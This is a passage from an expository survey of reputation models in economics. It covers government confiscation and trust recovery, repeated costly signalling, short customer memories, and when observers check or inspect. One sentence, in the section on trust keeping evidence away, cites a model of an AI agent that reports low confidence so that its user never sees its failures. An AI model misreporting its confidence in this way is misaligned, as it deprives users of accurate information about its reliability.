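Phelan looked for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which players' actions depend only on the current level of trust. He found that in such an equilibrium, an opportunistic government can neither always confiscate nor always behave well.

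Opportunists will not always confiscate. Suppose they did. Just after a confiscation, trust is 0.05, so no household produces. The government then has nothing to seize and loses nothing by setting the ordinary tax rate. If it does, households conclude that it must have been trustworthy, trust jumps to 0.98, and everyone produces the next period. An opportunist would therefore rather behave well for one period.

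Suppose instead that opportunists never confiscate. Households then produce at every level of trust, including 0.05, because they expect ordinary taxation from both types. They would produce again even in the period after a confiscation, so nothing deters a government from confiscating. In equilibrium, therefore, opportunists must sometimes confiscate and sometimes imitate the trustworthy type.

While trust is below the threshold, the opportunist confiscates just often enough to keep households indifferent about producing. The overall probability of ordinary taxation is then 0.6, so the opportunist confiscates with probability 0.4/(1 − μ). After ordinary taxation, the updating rule becomes

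next trust = *r* + μ(1 − *s* − *r*)/0.6 = 0.05 + 1.55μ

The table follows a government after a confiscation. The last column also depends on patience. The assumption is that an opportunist values a dollar next period at 95 cents, before allowing for the 5% chance of being replaced by then.

| Good periods since betrayal | Trust | Chance that an opportunist confiscates | Overall chance of confiscation | Households that produce |
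|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 42% | 40% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 53% | 40% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 71% | 40% | 87% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 or more | 0.98 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Just after a betrayal, the government could seize an average of $28 per household. If it takes only the tax, it gives up $21 but gains a better reputation worth exactly $21 to it, so it is willing to randomize between the two. At a trust of 0.72, every household already produces, so more trust cannot raise production. Taking only the tax now means giving up $75, and keeping trust from falling back to 0.05 is worth only about $65, so the government confiscates for certain.

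A government that taxes normally when trust is 0.72 thus proves that it is trustworthy, and trust rises to 0.98. Each further good period proves this again, but trust stays at 0.98 because the government may since have changed unseen. A confiscation when trust is 0.98 can only mean that the government has just changed. When trust is 0.43, a confiscation could also come from an opportunist that has been imitating the trustworthy type for three periods.

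The rise from 0.05 to 0.72 comes from attrition, as in the chain-store game. Only about 4% of opportunists would get through all four periods without confiscating, not counting any that were replaced. But in this model the process never ends, because new opportunists keep appearing by chance. In the long run, trust is at its ceiling in about two periods out of three, and the government confiscates in about one period out of seven.

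Phelan thought that this pattern roughly matched the history of governments that break their promises. Such governments betray the public unpredictably, the public regains its trust only gradually, and a government that has betrayed recently is more likely to do so again. He also noted that trust sometimes falls before any betrayal, which the model does not reproduce. He conjectured that a version in which the government's need for revenue varied visibly would reproduce it, because the public would lose trust as a fiscal crisis approached.

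### Recovery after betrayal

With fixed types, a single confiscation permanently reduces trust to zero. In Phelan's model, the reverse rate keeps distrust from being permanent. After a confiscation, households are certain that the government responsible was opportunistic, but there is a 5% chance that a trustworthy one is in office by the time they next decide. Because this chance is above zero, good conduct can raise trust again.

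A lower reverse rate slows recovery. Trust passes the threshold after four good periods when *r* = 0.05, seven when *r* = 0.01, and twelve when *r* = 0.001. As the rate approaches zero, the number of periods grows without limit.

Some households still produce right after a betrayal, however small *r* is, as long as it is above zero. With the payoffs used here, the share producing at that point falls from 28% toward 21% as *r* shrinks to zero. If *r* is exactly zero and households know that the government is opportunistic, nobody produces. Phelan compares this jump with the one at a prior of zero in the 1982 models, although the doubt there was about what the incumbent had been from the start, and here it is about what the government may have become since it last acted.

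The switch and reverse rates also change how an opportunist treats a good reputation. With fixed types, a sufficiently patient opportunist imitates the trustworthy type for ever in Phelan's Markov equilibrium, because one betrayal would permanently ruin its reputation. If types can change, however rarely, it confiscates as soon as trust passes the threshold, because trust can recover afterwards. In the example, an opportunist that has just confiscated can expect to collect an average of about $28 per household per period from then on, more than the $25 it would collect by taxing fully trusting households for ever.

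### What the uniqueness claim leaves out

Phelan proves that this is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, for any discount rate, as long as the switch and reverse rates are small enough that households are sometimes willing to produce and sometimes not. But he shows that other equilibria exist if behaviour can depend on more than the current level of trust.

For example, households might refuse to produce for four periods after any confiscation and then start again, with opportunists taxing normally after that. An opportunist that confiscates gains $75 at once but loses $25 of tax revenue in each of the next four periods. Discounted as before, these losses are worth about $78, so it prefers to tax normally. During the refusal, opportunists would confiscate often enough to make producing unattractive, though there would be nothing to take. Afterwards the two types act alike, and trust drifts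 toward 0.71 while households are certain of ordinary taxation.

So the claim that an opportunist must betray once it has enough trust depends on the restriction to Markov strategies. There is some reason to accept this restriction when observers are numerous and anonymous, because they would all have to keep the same count to punish a government for exactly four periods. Wolitzky considers the restriction acceptable in a descriptive model, but a problem for anyone who wants to show that reputation selects one equilibrium over others. The ceiling and floor on trust do not depend on it, and trust still lies between 0.05 and 0.98 in the equilibrium with a four-period punishment.

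### Rare replacement and lasting incentives

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, asked what unseen replacement guarantees across all Nash equilibria, Markov or not. They returned to the setting with one long-run player and a series of short-run ones. In each round, with probability ρ, a new firm replaces the old one without customers noticing. Each new firm is the committed type with probability π, the same as at the start of the game.

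Their bounds extend the earlier count of sceptical customers in the noisy product game. That count is the largest possible rise in the logarithm of trust, divided by 0.116, the minimum average rise from each sceptical customer.

With replacement, the probability that the original firm was committed and has survived to round *t* is at least π(1 − ρ)ᵗ. The largest possible rise therefore grows by −ln(1 − ρ), or roughly ρ, in every round, so sceptical customers can keep appearing forever. If ρ is one in ten thousand, they make up at most about one customer in 1,160 in the long run.

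Replacement also lets the count restart at any time. Whatever has happened so far, the probability that the present firm is a committed one that arrived this round is at least ρπ. With these numbers that is one in a million, so even a firm with a terrible record, if it works hard from now on, faces at most about 119 sceptical customers, plus those that further replacement slowly adds.

As Pei states them, the resulting lower bounds on a normal firm's average payoff are:

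at the start: *w*( −(1 − δ) ln π − ln(1 − ρ) )

after any history: *w*( −(1 − δ) ln(ρπ) − ln(1 − ρ) )

The expression in brackets limits the discounted average distance per round between customers' forecasts and the results of constant high effort. The function *w* converts that distance into a payoff. It is the largest convex function that never exceeds the least the firm could earn from constant effort when the customer's forecast is off by a given amount. In the product game, *w*(*z*) is 2 − 2*z*/0.116 until it reaches zero.

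With δ = 0.999 and fixed types, the firm's guarantee at the start is 1.92, as before. Replacing one firm in ten thousand each round lowers it by less than 0.002. With replacement, the firm is also guaranteed 1.76 after every history that has positive probability in equilibrium. It has no such lasting guarantee in this game when types are fixed.

Pei describes two opposite effects of replacement. It makes building a reputation less profitable, because customers never stop wondering whether the firm has changed, but it makes high payoffs sustainable later in the game. If replacement is frequent, the first effect outweighs the second. When one firm in ten is replaced each round, even an extremely patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of no more than about 0.19.

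Replacement can also be too rare. For both bounds to approach the Stackelberg payoff, which is 2 here, ρ must go to 0, δ to 1, and (1 − δ) ln ρ to 0. ρ can therefore be very small compared with the firm's impatience, but not exponentially small. The condition holds if the players interact more and more often while the yearly rates of interest and replacement stay the same. Ekmekci and colleagues also require the set of possible types to be rich enough that some committed type behaves almost as the player would most like to commit to behaving.

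In Phelan's equilibrium with a punishment phase, the guarantee can fail when change is too rare. If the punishment lasts as long as trust would take to recover, its length grows without limit as the reverse rate shrinks. For a government of fixed patience, the value of the game just after a confiscation falls to zero. A more patient government would lose less from the same wait, so the guarantee holds only if patience increases fast enough to offset the longer recovery.

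The theorem of Ekmekci and colleagues shows that the incentive to work hard lasts, which is a weaker result than lasting trust in the normal type. It shows only that customers' trust never falls so low that hard work could no longer win them back.

### Change by chance and change by choice

In all these models, a player's type changes at random, regardless of what he does or what observers think of him. The ceiling on trust requires even the most trusted player to face the same risk of turning bad as any other. If a player can influence his own type, that risk may vary with his reputation.

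Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) in which the type is the current quality of a firm's product. Quality is redrawn at random times, and the firm's investment at that moment determines how likely the new quality is to be high. Suppose customers learn only from breakdowns, which happen only to low-quality products. A highly trusted firm then has the most to lose from a breakdown, so it keeps investing, its quality never turns bad, and trust in it climbs toward 1. A firm that suffers a breakdown loses all its customers' trust and stops investing permanently. Trust therefore no longer has a ceiling below 1 or a chance of recovery, even though quality can still change.

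The outcome is different if customers learn only from breakthroughs, which happen only to high-quality products. A breakthrough raises trust to 1 for an instant, because time is continuous in this model and quality has had no time to change. The firm then has little to gain from another breakthrough and stops investing. Trust falls until investment becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. Trust in a firm that can choose its investment may therefore settle at an extreme or keep rising and falling, depending on what customers see.

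Observers sometimes control replacement themselves. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2026) models voters who watch an incumbent's performance and decide whether to keep him. Good politicians always make an effort, while opportunists may not. When it is hard to give opportunists an incentive to work, voters never fully discipline them, but every equilibrium eventually settles on a good politician, who works permanently. Voters achieve this by selection, removing incumbents until they find one worth keeping. Random replacement would interrupt that process by sometimes replacing a good politician with an opportunist. When incentives are easier to provide, some equilibria have sustained effort and others have some shirking even in the long run, so control over replacement does not ensure a good result.

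The lowest level to which trust can fall also depends on chance. Phelan's households trust a disgraced government a little only because it may have been replaced without their knowledge. *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) combines unseen random replacement with a choice to leave the market. Firms that have done badly give up their names, and some return under new ones. In the steady state, a newcomer's reputation equals the lowest among active firms, so a firm that falls below that level can recover by taking a new name, without waiting for customers to think that it may have changed.

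A market in names also affects the ceiling on trust. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, owners leave at random, but newcomers compete for the names they leave behind. Competent newcomers tend to buy average reputations and build them up. Inept ones buy either poor reputations or very good ones, which they then run down. In the earlier example, 5% of firms changed hands and half the buyers were inept, so trust could not exceed 0.975. If every buyer of a top name were inept, the limit for those names would fall to 0.95, and customers would face the greatest risk of an unseen change at the firms with the best records.

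## From 2009: how much repeated signals can reveal

An observer has to keep looking for evidence about a player whose type can change, even one she already knew well, but it is less obvious why a player with a fixed type should have to prove it twice. Kaya (2009), in *Repeated signaling games*, found that a costly signal repeated over time can separate fixed types completely. Roddie (2008), in *Repeated Signalling and Reputation*, obtained complete separation for types that occasionally change, and continued the work in *Signaling and Reputation in Repeated Games, II* (2012). In both Kaya's and Roddie's models, the observer can stop being certain of a player's type if the player stops signalling. Starkov kept the support restriction, which rules this out, and concluded that the observer's doubt about a strong type can shrink but never disappear.

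### Proof that has to continue

Suppose the investor's adviser can commission an independent audit of his accounts every month. An audit costs an honest adviser $1,000 and costs an opportunist $3,000, because the opportunist has to pay for forged records. The investor sees whether there was an audit, then pays that month's fee of $3,000 multiplied by her trust. Both types of adviser value a dollar next month at 99 cents.

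Suppose also that the investor fully trusts an adviser who has sent an audit every month so far, and doesn't trust at all one who has ever missed a month. An honest adviser then earns $2,000 a month after paying for his audit. An opportunist would spend $3,000 to earn $3,000, so he doesn't try. The first audit raises trust to 1, and the investor learns nothing new from later ones. The honest adviser keeps paying for them because the investor would stop trusting him if he didn't.

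This arrangement fails under the support restriction. If only honest advisers sent the first audit, it would permanently convince the investor that the sender was honest, and no further audits would be needed. But an opportunist could then spend $3,000 on one audit and collect $300,000 in fees. He would send the first audit too, so it would not prove that an adviser was honest.

Kaya studied repeated signals of this kind when the observer sees every action. She found that many sequences, some of them complex, can separate the strong type from the weak one. In the audit example, a sequence deters an opportunist if he could not gain by following it for any number of months and then stopping. The honest adviser must also prefer to continue at every stage.

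Some sequences cost the honest adviser more than necessary, so Kaya looked for the cheapest. Suppose the relationship lasts only two months, and a thorough audit in the first month, which would cost an opportunist $6,000, can replace the two ordinary ones. Without discounting, either plan deters him. An honest adviser would pay $2,000 for the two ordinary audits, so he prefers the thorough one if it costs him $1,500 but not if it costs him $2,500. In Kaya's general model, the best timing depends on how strongly each type prefers to spread its costs over time. An earlier version, Kaya's *Repeated Signaling Games* (2005), notes that many of the cheapest sequences include costly signals after the observer has become certain.

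In *Repeated Signalling Games and Dynamic Trading Relationships*, Vincent found the same pattern in trade. A seller repeatedly sets a price for a buyer who alone knows his own demand. The buyer's first purchase completely reveals his type, yet he keeps distorting the quantities he buys for the rest of the game.

### A reputation that lasts one period

Roddie's model gives the observer a reason to keep asking for proof, because the informed player's type may have changed since she last saw him act. There are many types, all of which act for gain, and higher types find effort less unpleasant. The incentive to work hard arises in five steps:

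1. Each type above the lowest works hard enough that the type below would not copy it.
2. The observer can therefore infer the player's current type from today's effort.
3. Types rarely change, so she expects the same type tomorrow, and therefore similar effort.
4. She treats him better tomorrow because she expects that effort.
5. Tomorrow's effort then replaces today's as evidence of his type, so he has to work hard again.

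For example, suppose workers differ in how many hours a day they would choose to work if nobody drew conclusions from it. Working *d* hours more or less than he prefers is as unpleasant to a worker as losing *d*² dollars. An employer pays a worker $8 a day for each hour she expects him to work, and workers value tomorrow's dollar as much as today's. Roddie derives what happens far from the end of a long game, when types (here, preferred hours) are closely spaced and almost never change.

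The laziest worker prefers not to work at all, and in equilibrium he doesn't. If he could pass for someone who works *a* hours, he would gain 8*a* − *a*² dollars, which is positive until *a* reaches 8. The others must therefore work at least eight hours to set themselves apart. Someone who prefers a two-hour day would most like to commit to six hours, but an employer who saw him work six would take him for the laziest type, so he works eight. Workers who prefer more than four hours can commit to the day they would choose if employers believed them, which is four hours longer than the day they prefer. Someone who prefers six hours therefore works ten.

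Roddie calls a minimum like these eight hours a *reputational standard*. He suggests such standards may explain why people comply with some norms either completely or not at all. For instance, relatively lazy people may accept a nine-to-five day because falling even slightly short would make them look much worse.

In the standard reputation models, a normal type gains by imitating a commitment type. Roddie's model has no commitment types, and each type gains by separating itself from worse ones. This changes how much patience a reputation requires. With a prior of one in a million, the 1989 result guarantees the firm that can choose high effort a payoff of at least 2δ¹⁹, which is 1.65 if δ is 0.99 but only 0.27 if δ is 0.9. In Roddie's model, impatience only lowers the standard a player must meet. If workers valued tomorrow's dollar at 75 cents, they would need to work six hours instead of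 eight. The observer's patience makes no difference, so a player can build a reputation even with someone more patient than himself.

The model achieves this by covering fewer games than the standard approach. It requires types and actions that can be ranked from low to high, and the informed player's payoff must be the sum of one part that depends on his own type and action and another that depends on the observer's response. Weinstein and Yildiz prove in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* that any finitely repeated game with commitment types is strategically equivalent to one in which players are uncertain only about the payoffs in each round, so doing without commitment types is a smaller advantage than it might seem.

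### Short periods and attrition

Starkov asks what fixed types can reveal if a single action has almost no weight. His main result rests on these assumptions:

- The informed player has one of finitely many types, which never changes.
- He always benefits from a better reputation.
- The observer never reconsiders a type she has ruled out.
- Periods are very short, and there is a limit to how costly an action can be, so one period's signal costs almost nothing.
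- Other public news may arrive, but it never identifies a type with certainty.
- The observer considers only her immediate payoff.

Suppose there are two types of player, strong and weak. If only the strong type took a certain action, that action would convince the observer permanently. As with a single day in college, a weak player would then lose almost nothing by copying it for one very short period. So the weak type must also take, with positive probability, every action that the strong type takes.

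The weak type may still take an action that the strong type never takes. Since any such action reveals him, he chooses the one that suits him best at that moment. If he sometimes reveals himself and sometimes imitates the strong type, he must be indifferent between the two. Signalling that affects the player's payoff can therefore proceed only by attrition, as in the chain-store game. In that game, a fight in the last round could prove that the incumbent was strong, because a single fight would reduce a weak incumbent's payoff enough to deter him. In Starkov's model, no single action reduces the weak type's payoff that much.

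Suppose the investor starts with a trust of 0.5 and an opportunist reveals himself with probability 0.2 each month. An honest adviser always sends the audit, so each one multiplies the odds that he is honest by 1/0.8. After *n* audits, trust is

1 / (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

The audits must now vary in thoroughness, because an opportunist stays indifferent only if each month's audit costs him exactly the fee he will receive. The table assumes, as before, that an audit costs an honest adviser a third as much.

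| Audits so far | Opportunists left, per 100 | Trust | Cost of latest audit to an opportunist | Cost to an honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.556 | $1,667 | $556 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.753 | $2,260 | $753 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.903 | $2,709 | $903 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.989 | $2,966 | $989 |

Trust reaches 0.99999 after fifty audits but never reaches 1, since some opportunists might have lasted that long. Each increase in trust makes imitation more profitable, so the audits must become more expensive for some opportunists to keep dropping out. Requiring evidence from the adviser daily would produce the same trust at the end of each month if an opportunist had about a 0.7% chance of revealing himself each day.

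Starkov's theorem doesn't fix the rate at 0.2. Different audits can give other rates, and there can also be periods when nobody drops out and the observer learns nothing. An investor who knows that her adviser has sent twenty audits can't tell how much they prove unless she also knows how often opportunists give up.

### Why models with two types mislead

In the two-type example, trust in an honest adviser approaches 1 if attrition continues indefinitely. But Starkov shows that adding a third type is enough to prevent observers from eventually learning the truth.

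Suppose a third of advisers are opportunists, a third are honest but careless in their research, and a third are honest and careful. Audits are less of a burden for a careless adviser than for an opportunist. If only opportunists drop out, at the same rate as before, the probability that an adviser is honest and careful after *n* audits is 1/(2 + 0.8ⁿ). It rises from 0.333 to 0.475 after ten audits and 0.497 after twenty, but never exceeds one half.

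The audits leave an opportunist exactly indifferent about continuing, so careless advisers, who have lower costs, strictly prefer to continue. They could start dropping out only after the investor had completely ruled out opportunists, which never happens. With any finite number of types, only the lowest is ever screened out, and the relative odds of the others stay the same. For this result Starkov also assumes *single crossing*, which means that between any two plans that might be optimal for some type, the types' preferences switch at most once from the lowest type to the highest.

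Players can reveal more if the information doesn't affect their payoffs. In one of Starkov's examples, types 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and the player's payoff equals the observer's expectation of his type. Type 2 can announce himself while types 1 and 3 make a different announcement. The observer learns whether the player is type 2, but only because she expects an average of 2 after either announcement, so no type gains by lying.

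With a continuous range of types, complete revelation in the limit becomes possible again. Starkov cites a bargaining model by Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2010) in which a small range of the lowest remaining types drops out each period, so the remaining range keeps shrinking. A modeller who approximated this range with a list of separate types could wrongly conclude that learning stops at the lowest one. Whether a long record can identify a player therefore depends partly on the seemingly technical choice between continuous and separate types.

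### Low prices as evidence of competition

Starkov applies his result to an argument Apple made when Epic Games accused it of monopolizing the market for apps on its phones. Apple pointed out that it had never raised the commission it charged app developers. In Starkov's model, a regulator tries to infer from a firm's prices whether the firm faces competition. Developers sometimes complain, which leads to an investigation. A fine is less likely if the regulator thinks competition is strong.

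Suppose a firm with no costs sells 1 − *a* units at price *a* if it dominates the market, and 1 − 2*a* if it faces strong competition. Fines aside, a dominant firm would charge 0.50 and earn 0.25 per period, while a competitive firm would charge 0.25 and earn 0.125. A dominant firm that charged the competitive price would earn 0.1875. It could easily afford to do this for a week, document the low price and then raise it again, so a short spell of low prices can't prove that a firm faces strong competition.

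A long one can be suggestive. Let trust here be the probability the regulator gives to strong competition. Suppose complaints arrive at a constant rate, and that the expected fine per period falls steadily from 0.0625 at a trust of 0 to nothing at a trust of 1. A dominant firm is indifferent between keeping the low price *a* and revealing itself when the profit it gives up equals the saving in fines:

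(0.5 − *a*)² = 0.0625 × trust

If trust rises as in the audit example, the price must fall from about 0.31 in the first period to about 0.26 in the tenth, and keep falling toward 0.25. Some dominant firms give up along the way, and those that remain look more and more like competitive ones.

A commission that stays the same is weaker evidence in this example. Once trust reaches the level at which a dominant firm is indifferent about keeping a given price, any further rise in trust would make it strictly prefer to keep that price. No more dominant firms would then abandon the price, so the regulator would learn nothing from another ten years at that price. Apple's record would be stronger evidence if its temptation to raise the commission had been growing, for instance because the market was expanding while the possible fine was not.

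Apple had also cut its commission for small developers in 2020. The judge doubted that competition was the reason and attributed the cut to pressure from investigations and lawsuits. This is consistent with the model, in which a dominant firm keeps its price low only because it fears a fine.

### Which assumptions suit which cases

An observer can reasonably give up her conviction about a player's type if that type may change. In Roddie's equilibrium, the chance of change can be tiny, because an observer surprised by low effort still finds a change of type more plausible than a large mistake by the old type. But if she rules out change, his solution no longer works. Roddie's partial analysis of that case suggests that, if a reasonable solution exists, all costly signalling takes place in the first period.

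Starkov asks what a reputation is worth if the type is fixed and any slip can ruin it. The answer depends on who is likely to slip. Suppose an adviser in the original example sends four audits and then stops. An opportunist who did this would have broken even, whereas an honest adviser would be giving up future earnings worth about $200,000. If people make costly mistakes less often than harmless ones, the investor has good reason to suspect an opportunist, even though she was certain of the adviser's honesty a month earlier. Her suspicion would be harder to defend if the audits cost an imitator far more than the fees they brought him, because sending any of them would then have been an expensive mistake for an opportunist.

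Starkov's result depends as much on short periods as on permanent conviction. If the adviser could commission a single audit that would cost an opportunist $300,000 and an honest adviser $100,000, the types would separate at once, even under the support restriction. An honest adviser would pay, because the fees that follow are worth $300,000, and an opportunist would gain nothing by copying him. Starkov accepts that in many settings a single act matters this much, or the player can bind himself in advance. He thinks his assumptions suit pricing better, since a firm can change its prices often and at no cost.

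Even where Starkov's assumptions hold, payoff-relevant signals can achieve at most attrition. He constructs an informative equilibrium for the pricing model but doesn't prove that one always exists. He notes that Swinkels (1999) found that if firms in the job-market model make their offers privately, all types pool and employers learn nothing from education.

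## From 2011: how trust changes the decision to check

In most of the models so far, the observer doesn't have to pay for evidence. But an investor who wants to know whether her adviser is honest may have to pay an accountant to check his books. She will do that only if she is unsure what the accountant will find, so her trust affects how much evidence she sees.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the investor can pay *k* for a perfect check before she follows this month's advice. If the adviser is an opportunist and she doesn't check, she loses *L*. Her doubt is 1 minus her trust, so her expected loss without a check is her doubt multiplied by *L*. A check removes that loss, so it pays if

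doubt > *k* / *L*

If a check costs $1,000 and an undetected opportunist costs her $10,000, the threshold is 0.1, and she checks only when her trust is below 0.9. At a trust of exactly 1 she expects to lose nothing, so she would pay nothing for a check, however large *L* is. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information* (Ali, 2016) applies the same principle to crowds, where a player buys only information "that can change her mind". Each person sees what her predecessors chose and can pay for evidence of her own. If people have only a few options, the crowd is sure to learn the truth eventually only if, for any price, however low, some of them can buy evidence at that price that is strong enough to overturn what the earlier choices suggest.

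An investor can stop checking before her trust reaches 1. An investor at 0.95 also declines to pay $1,000 to check. But unlike an investor whose trust is 1, she would pay $100 and could fall back below 0.9 after a run of bad advice.

Now suppose an honest adviser turns opportunist with probability 0.02 each month and never turns back. The investor sees neither the change nor her losses until she checks. In the *n*th month after a clean check, her doubt is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It rises from 0.096 in the fifth month to 0.114 in the sixth, so she checks again in the sixth month.

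An investor who assumes the switch rate is zero never checks again. After 100 months, the chance that her adviser has switched is about 87%. If an opportunist costs her $10,000 every month, her expected loss averages about $5,750 a month over that time.

Many investors would be unsure whether advisers change at all. The table shows when an investor who thinks the rate is either 0.02 or zero would next check.

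| Probability she gives to a rate of 0.02 | Next check after a clean one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6th month |
| 0.5 | 12th month |
| 0.2 | 35th month |
| 0.1 | never |
| 0 | never |

An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance of change behaves like one who has ruled it out, because her doubt can approach 10% but never exceed it.

She also learns about the rate itself from clean checks. If she starts at 0.5 and every check is clean, she checks in months 12, 25, 41, 61, 90 and 153, and then stops for good. Unlike the investor who assumed a rate of zero, she has a reason to stop. If the rate were 0.02, fewer than one adviser in twenty would still be honest after 153 months, so she will seldom be wrong to stop.

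The threshold also depends on what *L* includes. If an opportunist keeps costing the investor $10,000 a month until she catches him, checking this month also prevents later losses. Suppose she can replace him with an honest adviser at no cost. Checking every sixth month then costs her an average of about $654 a month in fees and losses, compared with $532 for checking every third month. An investor who counts only one month's loss therefore waits too long to check. Including later losses makes no difference if her trust is fixed at 1, because she multiplies any loss by zero.

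Checks are rarely perfect. If a check catches only half of opportunists, it is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to 0.2. She then waits until the twelfth month to check, and her doubt after a clean result is 12%.

### Trust that keeps evidence away

When evidence arrives only if the observer looks, high trust can sustain itself, and a small difference in initial trust can permanently change what an observer learns. Suppose two investors have advisers who never change type, and both would lose the same amount to an opportunist. The first starts with a trust of 0.88, which is low enough that she pays for a check and learns her adviser's type. The second starts at 0.92 and doesn't check, so her trust stays at 0.92. If her initial trust is accurate, eight in every hundred investors like her keep an opportunist indefinitely.

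The lending experiment had the same trap when trust was low, since bankers learned nothing about the borrowers they refused. An informed player may even seek distrust for this reason. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that can avoid a damaging failure by reporting low confidence, since the user sees the outcome only if she delegates the task.

When change can happen unseen, the trusting investor's doubt grows even without evidence. She will check again if the level it drifts toward is above *k*/*L*. Visible losses can also lead her to check, but only if she allows that dishonesty might explain them.

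### Checks that an opportunist can foresee

An opportunist can make the same calculation as the investor. If he knows that she checks every sixth month, he can put his books in order for that month and cheat in the other five. A clean result from her $1,000 check then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change how much she doubts him. She would be misled if she took it as proof of honesty.

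She can avoid this by checking at random. Suppose cheating in a given month earns an opportunist $3,000 if she doesn't check and costs him $12,000 in future fees if she does. He is indifferent about cheating when she checks with probability 3/(3 + 12), or 0.2. She is indifferent about checking when the overall probability of being cheated is 0.1. So if her doubt is 0.5, an opportunist cheats one time in five, and if it is 0.2, he cheats half the time. Once her doubt falls below 0.1, she trusts him enough that she never checks, and an opportunist always cheats.

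An opportunist might behave well now if his reputation were worth more later. Liu (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, studied this trade-off in a market where each customer must pay to see what a firm did in earlier rounds. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse is too old to appear in even the longest record any customer buys. It then exploits a customer's trust and starts rebuilding its reputation. In a working paper with the same title, Liu (2006) called this cycle "reputation renewal" and found that customers randomize over how much of the record they buy. If they all bought a long record, the firm would gain little from lapses, and later customers would have little reason to pay.

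### When the record is short

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, work through a simple case in which each customer sees only the previous round. They use the earlier game of high or low effort and expensive or cheap products, in which a normal firm now behaves as follows in equilibrium:

- If it worked hard last round, or has no record yet, the customer buys the expensive product and the firm slackens.
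- If it slackened last round, it works hard half the time. The customer, who knows that it is normal, buys the expensive product with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), which is about 0.49 if δ is 0.99.

In the long run, a normal firm works hard in only one round in three. Yet it earns an average of exactly 2 from the start of the game, as much as if it could commit to constant effort. This equilibrium requires customers' initial trust to be at least one half, though Liu's more general model does not.

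Certainty does not last in this market, even though the firm's type is fixed. Suppose trust starts at 0.5. A normal firm always makes low effort in the first round, so a second customer who sees high effort knows that the firm is committed. The third customer can't see the first round. She knows that a normal firm would have made high effort in the second round half the time, so after seeing high effort there, her trust is only ⅔. Distrust fades in the same way, because one round of high effort hides an earlier lapse. Forgetting thus has a similar effect to unseen replacement.

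In Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), customers see the last *K* rounds free of charge. In the equilibria that Mailath and Samuelson describe, an opportunistic firm waits until it has *K* clean rounds behind it, so that customers can no longer see any earlier lapse, and then produces the worst quality it can. While that new lapse is visible, customers know the firm is opportunistic, but they grow more willing to buy as the lapse recedes because they expect the firm to be working toward a clean record. If *K* is large enough, a very patient firm can expect almost its full commitment payoff after any history.

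Showing customers more past rounds may not discipline the firm. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022), customers see only how many times the firm took each action in the last *K* rounds. For a class of games in which the players' actions can be ranked, a patient firm can secure about its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if *K* is 1. But a longer memory can weaken customers' incentive to punish a lapse. A customer who learns that there was one lapse in the last twenty rounds, but not when, may reasonably expect high effort today and buy anyway.

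### Random or scheduled inspection

An inspector who can announce a policy in advance has more options than a customer who decides at the time. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) look for the best inspection policy for a regulator who wants a firm to make full effort at all times. The firm's product is either high or low quality, and the firm earns in proportion to its reputation for high quality. Quality can change at any moment, and effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone.

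Effort today pays only if the resulting quality survives until the next inspection. Let *T* be the time until that inspection, *r* the interest rate and λ the rate at which present quality wears off. Varas and colleagues show that the firm makes full effort if and only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(*r* + λ)*T*)] ≥ *q*

where *q* rises with the cost of effort. The left side is close to 1 if an inspection is imminent and close to 0 if it is far away.

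Suppose *r* + λ is 1.1 per year and *q* is 0.5. With scheduled inspections, the condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next is furthest off, so the regulator must inspect at least every 7.6 months. As each date approaches, the firm has more incentive than it needs, and the excess is wasted. If the regulator instead inspects at random, with the same probability each day, the firm's incentive stays constant and she needs only one inspection every 10.9 months on average, about 30% fewer than with a schedule.

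The disadvantage of random inspections is that one may come the day after the last, when there is almost nothing to learn. If the regulator also needs the information, for instance to steer students toward better schools, the best policy may start with a period without inspections, which Varas and colleagues call a "holiday". With the same numbers and a three-month holiday, she would inspect about 32% of firms as soon as it ended and the rest at random, at the same constant rate as before. The logic is the same as for the investor, who goes five months without a check because her doubt is still too small to justify the fee.

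It is best to use only scheduled reviews when information matters most and the firm needs little encouragement, and only random reviews when the regulator cares just about effort. Varas and colleagues think this fits current practice. Restaurant hygiene inspectors arrive unannounced because staff could clean the kitchen for a visit they expected, while American aviation rules require aircraft checks at set intervals.

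All this depends on the regulator keeping her commitment to inspect. If the policy works, the firm always makes full effort, so a regulator who cares only about effort learns nothing useful from an inspection and would rather save the money when one is due. An observer who checks only when her doubt passes a threshold would also skip it. But the regulator's confidence in the firm's effort is justified only as long as she keeps inspecting, even though that confidence makes inspections seem pointless. Varas and colleagues suggest that a law can bind her to inspect, as can a rule to inspect a fixed fraction of many firms each period.

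Without such a commitment, random inspection loses much of its appeal. A regulator who is free to decide each day will randomize only if inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for her. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) found that such a regulator can maximize compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while a firm is reporting its own violations.

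The best timing of inspections also depends on the nature of the work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) considers an agent on a long project who loses his job if an inspection finds him shirking. Periodic inspections are best if his work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. The agent's actions determine whether he prefers to face punishment at a known or an uncertain date.

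### Decisions that cannot be undone

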